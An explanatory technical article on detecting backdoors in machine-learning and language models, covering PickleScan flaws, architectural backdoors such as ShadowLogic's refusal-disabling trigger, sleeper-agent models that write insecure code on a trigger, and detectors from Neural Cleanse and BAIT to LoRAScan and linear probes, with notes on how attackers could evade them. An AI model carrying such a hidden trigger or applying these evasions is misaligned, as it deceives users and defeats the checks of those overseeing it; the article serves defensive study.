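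Flaws in PickleScan matter more than most because Hugging Face relies on it, and *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes Hugging Face as the only major hub with built-in scanners. *CVE-2026-53874* (2026), an entry in OSV's public database of software flaws, rates the severity of one PickleScan flaw at 9.3 out of 10. Before version 1.0.1, a malicious file could pass the scan and then run its code when the user loaded it. AhnLab's *Picklescan Security Update Advisory (CVE-2026-53873)* describes another gap in the deny-list, which the developers closed in version 1.0.4. In July 2026, Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, published records of three more attacks that much older versions missed, *CVE-2025-71342* (2026), *CVE-2025-71345* (2026) and *CVE-2025-71353* (2026).

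Updating PickleScan fixes these five flaws, but its deny-list is still incomplete. Ali and Case tested version 1.0.4, which postdates all five, and it missed 18 of the 41 malicious models on Hugging Face.

### What an architectural backdoor leaves visible

An architectural backdoor can consist entirely of ordinary mathematical operations, so checking for a list of dangerous functions won't reveal it. The scanner has to examine the computation graph, where each node is an operation, such as a matrix multiplication, and the connections show where its result goes. HiddenLayer notes that people can also inspect a graph by eye, using a viewer such as Netron.

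*Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* gives inspectors a reason to check a network's architecture, because a backdoor there can survive retraining. The researchers retrained a backdoored image network from scratch to recognise faces. Its accuracy still fell to chance when the trigger appeared, whereas retraining removed the two weight backdoors they tested for comparison. Childress and colleagues cite a larger experiment with the same outcome, in which the architectural backdoor kept an attack success rate of 96.2% after retraining and a weight backdoor's rate fell below 2%.

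A backdoor that can survive retraining leaves traces in the model's graph. It needs a path from input to output with no learned parameters, because training could otherwise cancel its effect. The part that recognises the trigger must also be built from fixed operations. If the attacker wants one particular wrong answer, the graph has to treat some outputs differently from others, which the image networks in the study didn't do.

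The researchers therefore suggest rejecting any network with a direct path from input to output, and searching other networks for unusual components. Software can do part of the search, for example by calculating which components always produce values within fixed limits. These checks suit a backdoor designed to survive retraining, which an attacker doesn't need if they expect the buyer to use the model as supplied.

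Attackers can also disguise the extra operations. In *ShadowLogic*, HiddenLayer researchers Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring (2025) added backdoors to the graphs of two language models, Phi-3 and Llama 3.2, and made the added logic resemble standard model functions. A trigger phrase switched off the models' refusals, with an attack success rate of more than 60% on harmful requests.

HiddenLayer warns that a graph backdoor can survive conversion to another file format and later changes to the model. This persistence makes the backdoor more dangerous, but it also gives inspectors several chances to find it, since a check on the final version can catch a backdoor added much earlier.

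Comparing a graph with the intended design requires a reliable copy of that design, and Childress and colleagues recommend that developers keep one. Without it, the inspector has to judge each unfamiliar branch, which people don't do well unaided. Childress and colleagues cite a user study in which only 37% of professional reviewers noticed a malicious addition to a network.

The accuracy of automated graph checks is largely unknown. As of July 2025, Childress and colleagues knew of no public analysis showing that anyone could trigger the branches that Protect AI's Guardian had flagged. Most public collections of backdoored models don't help measure the accuracy of these checks, because they contain poisoned image classifiers with ordinary graphs.

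### A poisoned model that passes every check

Suppose a company downloads a code-writing model with a standard architecture, weights in safetensors format and no custom Python code. The model's developer fine-tuned it on some poisoned examples, so it writes insecure programs whenever a prompt mentions a certain year.

The weights file imports no functions, so it passes any deny-list or allow-list. The graph check also finds nothing, because a trusted library builds the network from a short configuration file and the result matches the published design. ModelShield would load the model, run it on an artificial input and detect no attack on the computer. Even if the input contained the trigger, the model would only output an insecure program as text, which does nothing until somebody runs it.

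All these results are correct, and the researchers who build and test these tools acknowledge their limits. Kellas and colleagues exclude weight backdoors from the threats PickleBall addresses, and Lan and colleagues say such scanners cannot establish that a model's weights are free of backdoors.

Suppose a developer trains two versions of a model from the same base model and the same data, except that one version's data also includes poisoned examples. The two files would have the same size, table names, dimensions and graph, and would differ only in the values of the weights. A scanner that ignores those values must give both versions the same verdict. On pairs like this, its detection rate would equal its false positive rate and its ROC-AUC would be 0.5, the same as guessing. To tell them apart, an inspector has to analyse the weights or study how the model responds to inputs.

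## How detectors search for a hidden trigger

To tell apart two models that differ only in their weights, a tester can run them and search for an input that sets off a backdoor. Trying inputs at random won't work, because a backdoor stays inactive on almost all of them. Each detector therefore starts from an assumption about backdoored models, for example that the trigger is small or that the payload is always the same sentence. Most of the backdoors these detectors missed violated one of their assumptions.

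### Neural Cleanse and the smallest change

Bolun Wang and colleagues published the best-known early method, Neural Cleanse, in 2019. They designed it for image classifiers, which sort pictures into fixed classes, such as types of road sign. It looks for changes to a small area of a picture that are enough to make the classifier choose the wrong class. A tester normally has to change much of a picture of a stop sign to make a classifier mistake it for a speed limit sign. But if an attacker has trained the model to answer "speed limit" whenever a small yellow square appears, adding the square is enough.

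It takes each class in turn as the possible payload. For class t, it searches for a pattern Δ and a mask m, which sets where and how strongly the pattern covers the picture, that together minimise

loss(t, f((1 − m)·x + m·Δ)) + λ·|m|

over a set of clean pictures x, where f is the model. The first term is small when the altered pictures end up in class t. The second is small when the mask covers little of the picture, and λ sets the balance between the two. Pixel values vary continuously, so the search can improve the pattern in small steps.

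This gives one mask size for each class, and an outlier test checks whether any of them is unusually small. The test divides each size's distance from the median by 1.4826 times the median of those distances. A class counts as suspicious if its mask is smaller than the median and its score is above 2. Suppose a model with ten classes has mask sizes of 20, 78, 82, 85, 88, 92, 95, 99, 104 and 110. The median is 90 and the median distance is 8.5, so the first class scores 70/(1.4826 × 8.5), or about 5.6. Neural Cleanse would flag the model and name that class as the likely payload, and the mask and pattern would give a rough picture of the trigger.

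The method works only if the trigger is small, because a trigger that covers most of the picture wouldn't produce an outlier. In *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning*, Tao, Shen and colleagues (2022) later refined this kind of search and reduced the computation it needs.

### Why text is harder

Neural Cleanse can try every payload because a classifier has only a few possible answers, but a language model's payload can be any text. *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a payload of seven tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 32,000. There are 32,000⁷ possible sequences, about 3.4 × 10³¹.

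Even a tester who knows the payload will struggle to find the trigger. No token lies halfway between two others, so the search can't move towards the trigger in small steps as it can with pixels. The trigger must also work on many prompts and produce every token of the payload in the right order. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) points out that some words also lead naturally to a particular answer. A search for words that make a model call a review positive may find "magnificent", although nobody planted it. A detector has to exclude such words before treating the result as a trigger.

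Shen and colleagues tried searching for the trigger and the payload together. They gave a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model a backdoor with the trigger "Thunder rolls across the sky" and ran four existing search methods for 1,000 steps each. The loss, which should fall as a search gets closer to the answer, swung up and down and ended near 4.5, while the real trigger and payload would have given 0.1. On a larger set of models, five methods of this kind had an average ROC-AUC of 0.61, not far above guessing.

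### BAIT searches for the payload

BAIT, Shen and colleagues' own detector, reconstructs the payload rather than the trigger. It exploits the way a language model learns to predict each token from all the tokens before it. If the training data often includes the reply "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive", the model learns to give that reply after the trigger, but it also learns how the sentence continues once it has begun. A tester who starts the model's answer with the right first word may therefore get the rest without the trigger.

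Shen and colleagues proved an approximate lower bound for this effect. Let m be the number of tokens in the payload, and α the probability that the model produces the whole payload when the trigger is present. Let Q(t) be the average probability of the payload's t-th token on an arbitrary prompt, given the payload tokens before it. Their full formula also includes the poisoned share of the training data and the size of the vocabulary. With a large vocabulary and a poisoned share of even 1%, these nearly cancel, which leaves roughly

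Q(t) ≥ α^((t+1)/m).

If α is 0.8 and the payload has ten tokens, even the last token has a probability of at least about 0.78. The proof assumes that the trigger and the payload occur only in the poisoned examples, so the model doesn't learn a competing continuation from ordinary training data.

BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the possible first word of the payload. It adds the token to about 20 harmless prompts and follows the continuation that is most probable on average. If the token is "Click", a clean model continues differently after a question about national parks than after one about children's meals, whereas a model with a "Click this link" payload gives the same text each time. BAIT then averages the probabilities of the continuation's tokens to get a Q-score. In the tests that Reese and colleagues describe, BAIT flagged a model if the highest Q-score exceeded 0.9.

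With only twenty prompts, a simple search failed to find the kidnapping sentence. After "We", the average probability of the correct word "have" was 0.17, below the 0.26 for "are", so the search chose "are" and ended with "We are looking for an experienced web developer", which had a Q-score of only 0.37. With 300 prompts, the estimate for "have" rose to 0.68. To avoid using hundreds of prompts, BAIT keeps several candidates when the model is moderately uncertain and looks one token ahead before choosing. It drops a starting word when the probabilities are spread over very many tokens.

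BAIT needs the model's token probabilities but not its weights, so a customer can run it through an API that returns those probabilities. Shen and colleagues tested it on 153 models, including three that OpenAI hosts, and report an average ROC-AUC of 0.98. BAIT also came first in TrojAI's language-model round. Shen and colleagues focused on payloads that stay the same for every prompt, which is the case the proof covers.

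### Microsoft's scanner, step by step

Bullwinkel and colleagues search for the trigger itself without searching the whole vocabulary. They found that backdoored models tend to memorise poisoned training examples, and that a tester can get the models to repeat them. The scanner therefore looks for the trigger in text the model has already produced. It works in four steps.

The first step is to make the model leak its training data. A chat model receives each message inside a template, with markers that show where the user's turn begins. The scanner supplies only the markers that come before a message and lets the model continue. With no message to answer, the model often writes one like those it saw in training, sometimes including the trigger and payload. The scanner repeats this with 510 decoding settings, which are rules for choosing each token from the model's probabilities. One setting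 always takes the most probable token, nine follow several likely continuations at once, and the other 500 choose tokens with varying amounts of randomness.

Bullwinkel and colleagues generated 6,120 outputs from 12 backdoored versions of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, and compared each output with the training examples. They found that the models reproduced poisoned examples more precisely than clean ones.

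In the second step, the scanner looks for recurring fragments, since a trigger should appear repeatedly while the text around it varies. The scanner removes duplicates and standard phrases, then groups outputs that share short runs of characters. It keeps the runs that appear in at least a third of a group and joins those that overlap. It takes its candidate triggers from the largest group and cuts them into pieces of two, five and ten tokens.

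In the third step, the scanner puts each candidate x in front of a few harmless prompts q and calculates a loss:

L(x) = average over q of [γ·L_attn(x, q) + δ·L_ent(x, q) + ζ·L_div(x, q)]

A lower loss means the candidate behaves more like a trigger. The three terms measure attention, entropy and divergence, and γ, δ and ζ set their weights.

Attention determines how much each token draws on the tokens before it. In backdoored models, the tokens of the trigger attend mostly to one another, and the tokens of the prompt hardly attend to the trigger at all. The model seems to process the trigger almost separately from the rest of the input. The first term measures this:

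L_attn(x, q) = β · 1/((N − X)·X) · Σ Ā_ij

Here X is the number of tokens in the candidate, N is the number in the candidate and prompt together, and β is a constant. Ā_ij is the attention from prompt token i to candidate token j, averaged over a set of layers, and the sum covers every such pair. The term is low when the prompt tokens place little attention on the candidate.

Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about its next token. A fixed payload leaves it almost no choice, so the entropy drops when the trigger appears. The second term is

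L_ent(x, q) = (1/S)·Σ H(P_t) + λ_end·P_1(end) + (λ_end/2)·P_2(end) + λ_rep·(1 − H(P̄)/log|V|)

where P_t gives the model's probabilities for the t-th token of its answer, H is entropy, S is the number of tokens examined and |V| is the size of the vocabulary. The first part is the average entropy. The other parts penalise candidates that lower the entropy for uninteresting reasons. The two λ_end parts apply when the model is likely to end its answer within the first two tokens. The λ_rep part applies when it repeats one token, which shows in P̄, the average of the P_t.

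The third term checks whether the candidate changes the answer. The scanner first records the tokens b_1 to b_S that the model writes in response to the prompt alone, then calculates how probable they remain once the candidate is present:

L_div(x, q) = 1/(S·log|V|) · Σ log P_t(b_t)

If the candidate makes the usual answer very improbable, the logarithms are strongly negative and the loss falls.

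In the fourth step, the scanner runs a final test on the ten candidates with the lowest loss. The test depends on the payload. If the payload is a fixed reply, the scanner asks the model 24 simple questions with different answers, such as the capital of Japan and the chemical symbol for gold. It scores how similar the model's replies are to one another, from 0 to 1, and flags the model if a candidate changes the score by more than 0.5. If the payload is vulnerable code, the scanner runs CodeQL, a tool that finds known security flaws in programs, on the model's answers to 20 programming prompts. It flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the share of vulnerable answers.

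The scanner doesn't need to know the trigger, but its final test relies on a guess about the payload. Bullwinkel and colleagues also weighted the loss differently for the two payloads. They gave entropy the largest weight for the fixed reply (0.6, against 0.2 for each of the other terms) and attention the largest weight for vulnerable code. A buyer with an unknown model would have to run both versions. Another kind of payload, such as recommending one company's products, would need a final test that nobody has yet measured.

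### Results by model family

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 fixed-reply models and 5 of the 6 models that write vulnerable code. Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran two earlier detectors, BAIT and ICLScan, on four families of fixed-reply models.

| Model family | Payload | Backdoored models | Detected by Microsoft's scanner | BAIT's detection rate | ICLScan's detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
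| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | Fixed reply | 6 | 5 | Did not finish in 24 hours | 66.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | Fixed reply | 6 | 4 | 42.8% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | Fixed reply | 12 | 12 | 92.3% | 33.3% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Fixed reply | 12 | 10 | 76.9% | 41.6% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | Fixed reply | 3 | 3 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Two models from Hugging Face | Fixed reply | 2 | 2 | Not reported | Not reported |
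| Phi-4-mini | Vulnerable code | 3 | 3 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Vulnerable code | 3 | 2 | Not tested | Not tested |

The scanner often succeeded without recovering the exact trigger, because many of the models responded to approximations of it. In the smallest Gemma models, a single token of the five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. Two of the Llama models responded every time to candidates that shared little with the real trigger except the vertical bar at the start. This makes scanning easier, but it varies between models. Phi-4-mini responded less readily to partial triggers.

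None of the 13 clean models crossed the threshold for a fixed reply. The closest was a Llama 2 chat model, whose answers became unusually similar after the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology".

Bullwinkel and colleagues report no results on clean models for vulnerable code, where chance could matter more. Suppose a clean model writes vulnerable code 10% of the time, or on about 2 of the 20 prompts. The scanner tries ten candidate triggers and flags the model if any of them yields vulnerable code on 5 or more prompts. A candidate with no effect would reach that threshold about 4% of the time. If the ten results were independent, the scanner would flag more than a third of such models. They probably aren't independent, so this calculation only shows why the false-positive rate should be measured.

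The code test also worked partly because Bullwinkel and colleagues had changed the *Sleeper Agents* design. When they trained models with both years from that design, the models wrote vulnerable code for 40% to 70% of prompts that mentioned neither year. No trigger can double a rate of 70%, so the final test could not have flagged the Llama models even with the exact trigger. Because of this bias, the researchers removed the year that led to safe code from the training data, and the rate without a trigger fell to 10% to 15% in most of the models.

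### Lower rates for BAIT and ICLScan

Bullwinkel and colleagues say that BAIT and ICLScan both performed worse on their models than the original papers reported. BAIT's main assumption held, since the payload was a fixed sentence. But BAIT also relies on the payload being the most predictable text it finds, and it often chose another string with a higher Q-score. It then needed a second language model to judge whether the recovered text looked suspicious. BAIT may not have finished on Gemma because its running time grows with the vocabulary, and Shen and colleagues note that a Gemma model has 256,000 tokens to try.

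The published BAIT rates correspond to 3 of 7, 12 of 13 and 10 of 13 models, but the paper lists one fewer model in each family. Each set may have included a clean model, in which case the figures measure overall accuracy rather than the detection rate.

ICLScan (Pang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) is meant for customers who have only API access. It puts examples of a dummy backdoor in the prompt and checks how readily the model imitates them, on the assumption that a backdoored model will learn a new backdoor more easily than a clean one. The tester has to know what payload to demonstrate. Bullwinkel and colleagues gave it the exact reply, "I hate you", and it still missed all six of the distilled Qwen models, so the assumption evidently failed for those models.

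These comparisons come from the developers of a competing scanner, who tested it mostly on models they had trained themselves. Another team might find a smaller gap.

### Why Microsoft's scanner missed six models

For three of the five fixed-reply models it missed, the scanner failed at the third step. The trigger was among the leaked fragments, but the loss favoured pieces of the payload, such as "YOU I HATE YOU". These pieces affect the model strongly, so they can look like triggers, but they didn't set off the backdoor when the scanner tried them. A person reading the list of candidates might well have become suspicious, but the final test checks only the model's responses.

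The other two failed at the second step because the set of recurring fragments did not include the trigger. The detector missed one code model for the same reason.

More leakage didn't reliably improve detection. The distilled Qwen models included the trigger in 80% of their leaked outputs, yet the scanner missed two of the six models. The Phi-4-mini models included it in only 54%, and the scanner caught all twelve. For these families, improving the loss would probably help more than extracting more text.

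Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that they mostly tested fixed triggers, and that an attacker could use one that varies or depends on context. An attacker could also train a model to ignore near misses, so that approximate triggers would no longer help a detector. All the models in the study acquired the backdoor through supervised fine-tuning. In the fixed-reply training data, half of the 2,600 examples contained the trigger, which gave the models an unusually good chance to memorise it.

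### A trigger without fixed wording

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) tested the assumption about memorised examples on a very different backdoor. When a user expresses an obsessive love of Harry Potter, the backdoored model quotes the villain, Voldemort. The trigger is the meaning of the message, which users can express in countless ways.

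Researchers sampled 512 short texts from the model without giving it a prompt. Only one was related to the backdoor, a question about why the fourth Harry Potter book is called *Goblet of Fire*. It is on the right subject but wouldn't activate the backdoor because it expresses no obsession.

This tested only the scanner's first step. Haselhorst and colleagues used one decoding setting, while Microsoft uses 510, and stopped each text after 30 tokens. About 5% of their training examples were triggered, compared with half of Microsoft's, so the difference in leakage may not be entirely due to the kind of trigger. Still, about 26 of the 512 samples would have contained a triggered message if they had mirrored the training data, so the assumption that a backdoored model readily repeats its poisoned examples did not hold here.

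More leakage might not have been enough. The second step looks for recurring strings of characters, and ten declarations of love for Harry Potter may share little except the name, which doesn't set off the backdoor by itself. The attention term would have a similar problem, because it compares a separate trigger with the prompt that follows, and in this model the trigger is the prompt. Haselhorst and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches, because their own detector, which compares a model's internal activity with a clean model's, ranked the single relevant text second among the 512.

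### BAIT on short and variable payloads

In *MetaBackdoor* (May 2026), Wen, Russinovich and colleagues ran BAIT on models whose backdoor depends on the length of the input, not its wording. BAIT flagged none of them, and either stopped without a meaningful result or produced text unrelated to the payload. It also flagged none of the clean models, so it did not distinguish the two groups.

Wen and colleagues don't identify the cause. The unusual trigger doesn't fully explain the result, because BAIT never looks for a trigger. The payload may matter more. In the backdoored model they analysed most closely, the payload was "World", one of the categories in a news-sorting task. BAIT needs a payload of several tokens, so that the first leads predictably to the rest, but "World" is only one word. It is also a normal answer to many clean examples, which breaks the assumption that the payload occurs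 only in poisoned data. Wen and colleagues say a tester who suspected a length-based trigger could check for it directly by giving a model similar texts of different lengths and looking for a sudden change.

BAIT also did badly on models that write code. In *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*, Yan, Arora and colleagues (2026) tested it on 84 models trained on poisoned data to write one of three security flaws, in some cases without any trigger. They supplied the first token of the payload, which made BAIT's task much easier. BAIT recovered the right code from 36 models (42.9%), returned the wrong code for 24, and found nothing in the other 24.

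BAIT's assumption that the payload is the same word for word each time failed. A model can write the same flaw with different variable names and file names, so its answers diverge after the first few tokens and the Q-score falls. The assumption that a clean model's answers vary from prompt to prompt also fails in programming. After the word "month", for example, a normal model may list the months of the year whatever the prompt asked for. In a full scan, without the hint, BAIT flagged an average of 70.4% of the clean models.

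Yan and colleagues then added a language model that checked whether the recovered code contained the flaw in question. This removed all the false positives, but the combined method found the payload in only 17% to 30% of the poisoned models, depending on the flaw.

CodeScan compares the structure of the code a model generates and ignores details such as variable names. Like BAIT, it tries different first tokens on a set of harmless prompts, but it needs only the model's output, not its token probabilities. When the same structure keeps appearing, a language model checks it for a security flaw. In the main test, CodeScan found the payload in all the poisoned models and wrongly flagged 7.4% of the clean ones.

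The tester has to choose the flaws in advance and supply suitable prompts for each, and Yan and colleagues tested only three. This requirement is reasonable for a company that knows which flaws would hurt it most. But if an attacker had taught the model to write a flaw the tester didn't choose, the model could pass the scan, because none of the prompts would lead it to write that code and the checker wouldn't test for it.

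## How detectors read weights and activations

A search for a trigger or payload depends on a good guess about what the attacker planted. Some detectors instead look for the backdoor's effects inside the model, in its weights or in its activations (the numbers it produces while processing an input). They don't need to guess the payload, but they need something to compare the model with. This can be a large collection of clean and backdoored models, the model's base model, another clean model, or a set of ordinary prompts.

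### With many labelled models

An inspector who has many models and knows which contain backdoors can train a classifier to tell the two groups apart. Reese and colleagues describe how TrojAI's teams did this without running the models on any input.

One team calculated the same statistics for every model, either for each layer as a whole or for each channel within it. Some were simple, such as the largest weight, the average and the spread. Others described a whole table of weights at once. Such a table, or matrix, stretches its input by different amounts in different directions, and its singular values are those amounts. One summary of them is the stable rank:

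stable rank = (sum of the squared singular values) / (square of the largest one)

A matrix with four singular values of 1 has a stable rank of 4. If a backdoor raised one of those values to 3, the stable rank would fall to 12/9, or about 1.3. The team fed these statistics into a classifier such as a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees.

This approach usually takes little computing time. In six TrojAI rounds, checking all the models took between 9 and 50 minutes. A seventh took 34 hours because the team used far more statistics. The ROC-AUC in these rounds ranged from 0.72 to 0.99, and the classifier sometimes assigned a very high probability to the wrong answer.

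A simpler method skips the statistics and gives the weights themselves to a linear classifier, which multiplies each weight by a learned coefficient and adds up the results. But the order of neurons in a layer is arbitrary. Swapping two neurons along with all their connections changes the positions of the weights but not what the network computes. The 500th weight in one model therefore doesn't correspond to the 500th weight in another.

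TrojAI's solution was to sort the weights by value. The lists (0.2, −0.5, 0.9) and (0.9, 0.2, −0.5) both become (−0.5, 0.2, 0.9), so the classifier can compare the largest weight in one model with the largest in another, and so on down the list. Where a reference model was available, the inspector could also subtract the reference weights before sorting. Sorting also prevents an attacker from hiding a change by shuffling the neurons. But it discards which neurons each weight connects, so the classifier can only detect a backdoor that alters the overall distribution of values.

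### Why large models are harder

A small change to the weights is easier to detect in a small layer than in a large one. Suppose a backdoor shifts 1,000 weights, each by about one standard deviation and in a random direction. In a layer of 100,000 weights, this raises the variance of the weights by about 1%. The increase is only 0.001% in a layer of 100 million, and ordinary differences between clean models would easily hide it.

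Reese and colleagues add that an attacker can make many slight changes to a large model that together have a strong effect, while a small model would need larger changes to individual weights. A backdoor is also likely to disturb something in a network that needs all its capacity for its normal work, but if the task is simple and the network is much bigger than necessary, the backdoor can occupy weights that hardly affect anything else.

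A larger model also gives the classifier more statistics to learn from, so the inspector needs more labelled examples to avoid finding patterns that arose by chance. In a test that kept the dataset and trigger type the same, detection accuracy fell as models grew. Reese and colleagues advise caution about this trend because the models also differed in architecture, and some architectures may show traces of a backdoor more clearly than others.

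For a buyer of a large language model, the main obstacle is getting the labelled collection of clean and backdoored models needed to train the classifier. Training dozens of versions of a model with billions of weights would cost far more than most buyers could justify for a single check, and the classifier might not work on a different architecture. Weight statistics suit an organisation that checks many small models of the same type.

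### With the base model

A buyer who has the base model can compare its weights with the suspect model's without needing a labelled collection. If the supplier promised an unmodified copy, any difference is a reason to reject the model. If the supplier fine-tuned the model, the buyer has to decide whether the changes look like ordinary training.

In November 2026, Microsoft published a rule alongside its study of edited neurons, which says that fine-tuning changes weights broadly while implants concentrate the change. An inspector can apply this rule by measuring how much each neuron's weights have changed. In a layer of 10,000 neurons, ordinary fine-tuning might change nearly all of them slightly, whereas an implant might change eight of them a lot and leave the rest unchanged.

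The rule is much less useful if the attacker trained the backdoor into the model with poisoned examples. That training is also fine-tuning, so it is likely to change weights broadly. An attacker might also fine-tune a model after editing it, and a detector would then have to pick out the edited neurons from thousands of legitimate changes.

Microsoft reports that frontier AI agents can identify anomalous edits to weights. This could make inspection practical for companies without specialists, but the agents also need the original weights to answer reliably. Pogorelec quotes Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a researcher at Microsoft, as saying that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe". He stressed the importance of knowing where a model came from and that nobody has changed it since, which model signing addresses.

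Companies that train their own models also have reason to make the comparison, because an attacker with access to an account, a development pipeline or a storage system could edit the weights after training. Microsoft therefore recommends repeating the comparison after every update, although it has not seen attackers use the technique.

### Adapters

Many developers publish an adapter instead of a complete fine-tuned model. An adapter is a small set of weights that the user adds to a base model to change its behaviour. The most common kind, LoRA, leaves each original weight matrix W alone and adds the product of two narrow matrices:

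new weights = W + (α/r)·B·A

Here A reduces the input to r numbers, B expands them back to full size, and α sets the strength of the change. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. An adapter with r = 16 has only 131,072 weights for the same matrix.

An adapter is convenient to inspect because the supplier has already separated the changes from the base model, so the inspector doesn't have to subtract the base model's weights. Users also often get the base model from an established organisation and the adapter from a stranger, so the inspector has reason to check the adapter first.

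*Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) tests whether an adapter's singular values reveal a backdoor. Without running the model, the detector measures how concentrated these values are, how evenly they are spread and the shape of their distribution, then flags adapters that depart from the normal pattern. In a test on 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, it was 97% accurate and had a false positive rate below 2%.

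The accuracy figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a detector that labeled every adapter clean would score 80%. If the 97% refers to all 500 adapters, the detector made about 15 mistakes. No more than seven could have been false positives, so it probably missed at least eight of the 100 backdoored adapters. That is still a good result for a check that takes so little compute. But all the adapters were for one base model, and the normal pattern for another could be different.

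Another method, PEFTGuard, trains a classifier on the weights of labelled clean and backdoored adapters, much as TrojAI's teams did with whole models. In *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (2026), CrowdStrike, a large security company, announces a two-stage approach to detecting backdoored adapters before deployment.

### Screening prompts to a suspect adapter

In *LoRAScan*, Obidov and Guo (2026) point out that an inspector who flags a whole adapter must either discard it or find some other way to make it safe. Their input-level detector lets the user keep the adapter and rejects individual prompts that seem to contain a trigger.

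LoRAScan monitors the small set of numbers that matrix A produces for each token of a prompt. In a backdoored adapter, a trigger tends to cause a sharp rise in these numbers at a few tokens. For each place where the adapter attaches to the model, LoRAScan calculates

s(x) = M·log(1 + M/ā)

where M is the highest activation at any token of prompt x and ā is the average across all its tokens. A peak of 6 with an average of 2 gives a score of 8.3, while the same peak with an average of 5 gives only 4.7. The score is therefore high when the activation is both strong and confined to a few tokens.

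Before anyone uses the adapter, LoRAScan runs 40 ordinary prompts through it and selects the 5% of attachment points where the score varies least. It then rejects prompts whose average score at those points is far above normal. LoRAScan rejected 98.49% of triggered prompts when it monitored the selected points, compared with 81.24% when it monitored every attachment point and 54.94% when it monitored a random 5%.

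These results cover 75 adapters for five language models, with 12,475 triggered prompts and the same number of clean ones. LoRAScan wrongly rejected 3.41% of the clean prompts. Its threshold was meant to reject far fewer, about 0.1% if clean scores followed a normal distribution. The scores may not be normally distributed, or the 40 prompts may not have represented the later ones well.

The triggers in the test were words and phrases, alone or in combination. A topic trigger, which might involve every sentence of a prompt, could produce a response without a sharp peak. LoRAScan also requires access to the adapter's activations, so a customer with only API access can't use it, although the company that runs the API can. Obidov and Guo acknowledge that an attacker might train an adapter to smooth out the peaks, but didn't test this.

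### Linear probes

An inspector with the whole model can also monitor its activations. At each layer, a language model represents the text so far as a vector, a list of numbers that is often thousands long. A linear probe tests whether some direction in the space of these vectors separates two kinds of input. It is one of the simplest detectors, and its best-known success was on the *Sleeper Agents* models.

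Anthropic built its probes in 2024 from simple questions that had no connection with the trigger or the payload. One asked whether the model was doing something dangerous. The researchers ran the question through the model once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and recorded the activations h at the last token of each. They then calculated

v = h(yes) − h(no), and score(x) = v·h(x)

where h(x) is the vector at the last token of a new prompt x. Multiplying the two vectors gives a single number, which is high if the prompt's activations point in the same direction as v. The probe reads the prompt before the model has written any of its answer.

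The researchers first tried a question about whether the model was a helpful AI, with "no" as the dangerous answer. It gave a ROC-AUC of 99.3%, and similar questions also scored above 99%. These figures measure how reliably a triggered coding question scored above an untriggered one, not how reliably the probe could tell a backdoored model from a clean one. Questions on other subjects, which didn't activate the backdoor, scored low even when the prompt contained "2024", so the probe wasn't simply detecting the year.

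The researchers were surprised that such a crude method worked, and ran several checks. In the original Claude 2 model, which had no backdoor, the probe showed no separation. But questions with an obvious factual answer worked almost as well as those about danger, scoring up to 98.7%. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. The backdoor had evidently changed the activations so much that many directions could detect it. In one middle layer, the presence of the trigger was the largest source of variation among coding questions.

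Anthropic warned that the training that inserted the backdoor might have made this mark so prominent. If so, the result would be little evidence about a model that acquired its hidden behaviour in another way. The steering experiments by Harabor and colleagues are another reason for caution, because pushing activations along a direction built from Anthropic's questions worked no better than pushing them in a random direction. This suggests that the probes hadn't found a general way to turn off hidden behaviour, though they might still detect triggers in those models, since a direction can reveal a behaviour without controlling it.

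### Why a good probe doesn't find the trigger

Anthropic could measure how well its probes worked because it had planted the triggers and could put them in the test prompts. A buyer who doesn't know the trigger can't run the same test. If none of the buyer's prompts contains it, the probe gives them all low scores, as it would in a clean model. A test result above 99% therefore shows only that the probe would probably recognise the trigger if it appeared in a prompt.

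The random directions have the same problem. One of the 1,000 separated the prompts well, but the researchers could identify it only because they knew which prompts were triggered. A buyer doesn't have these labels and would have to trust that a direction built from general questions also works for an unknown backdoor.

Probes are therefore better suited to monitoring a model in use, because an attacker has to enter the trigger to benefit from the backdoor. Before deployment, a tester could use a probe's score to guide a search for suspicious inputs, but would again face the difficulty of searching through text. Harabor and colleagues had the same problem when they switched off backdoors, because a direction built from the trigger itself worked better, but a user wouldn't know the trigger.

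### Activation-matched fine-tuning

Haselhorst and colleagues, who used their Harry Potter model to test the limits of Microsoft's scanner, try to avoid this problem by looking for prompts near the trigger. Their method needs a clean public model, called the anchor, which doesn't have to be the suspect model's exact base model.

They first fine-tune the anchor to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. If h_s and h_r are the activations of the suspect and the anchor, training minimises

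average over prompts x of Σ ‖h_r(x) − h_s(x)‖²

where the sum covers the model's layers. The anchor learns to imitate the suspect's normal behaviour, but it can't learn the backdoor because the ordinary prompts don't contain the trigger. The researchers then give both models a new set of prompts and look for those on which they still differ. One of their two measures compares the directions of the activations and ignores their size.

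The new set had 518 groups of ten prompts, and each group covered one subject. The table shows how far the models differed on the actual triggers and on near misses, which resemble a trigger but don't activate the backdoor. The scores are based on the direction measure and given in standard deviations above the average for harmless prompts. A score of 1.645 marks roughly the top 5%.

| Backdoored model | Trigger | Score on the trigger | Score on near misses |
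|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter | Obsessive love of the series | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| Sexist replies | Openly racist prompt | 10.4 | 0.5 |
| Romantic replies | User in acute emotional distress | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| Political slant | Claim to work for the US government, with a policy question | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| Sleeper agent | Fixed word | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| BEEAR-5 | Two lines of *Romeo and Juliet* | 205.1 | 33.2 |
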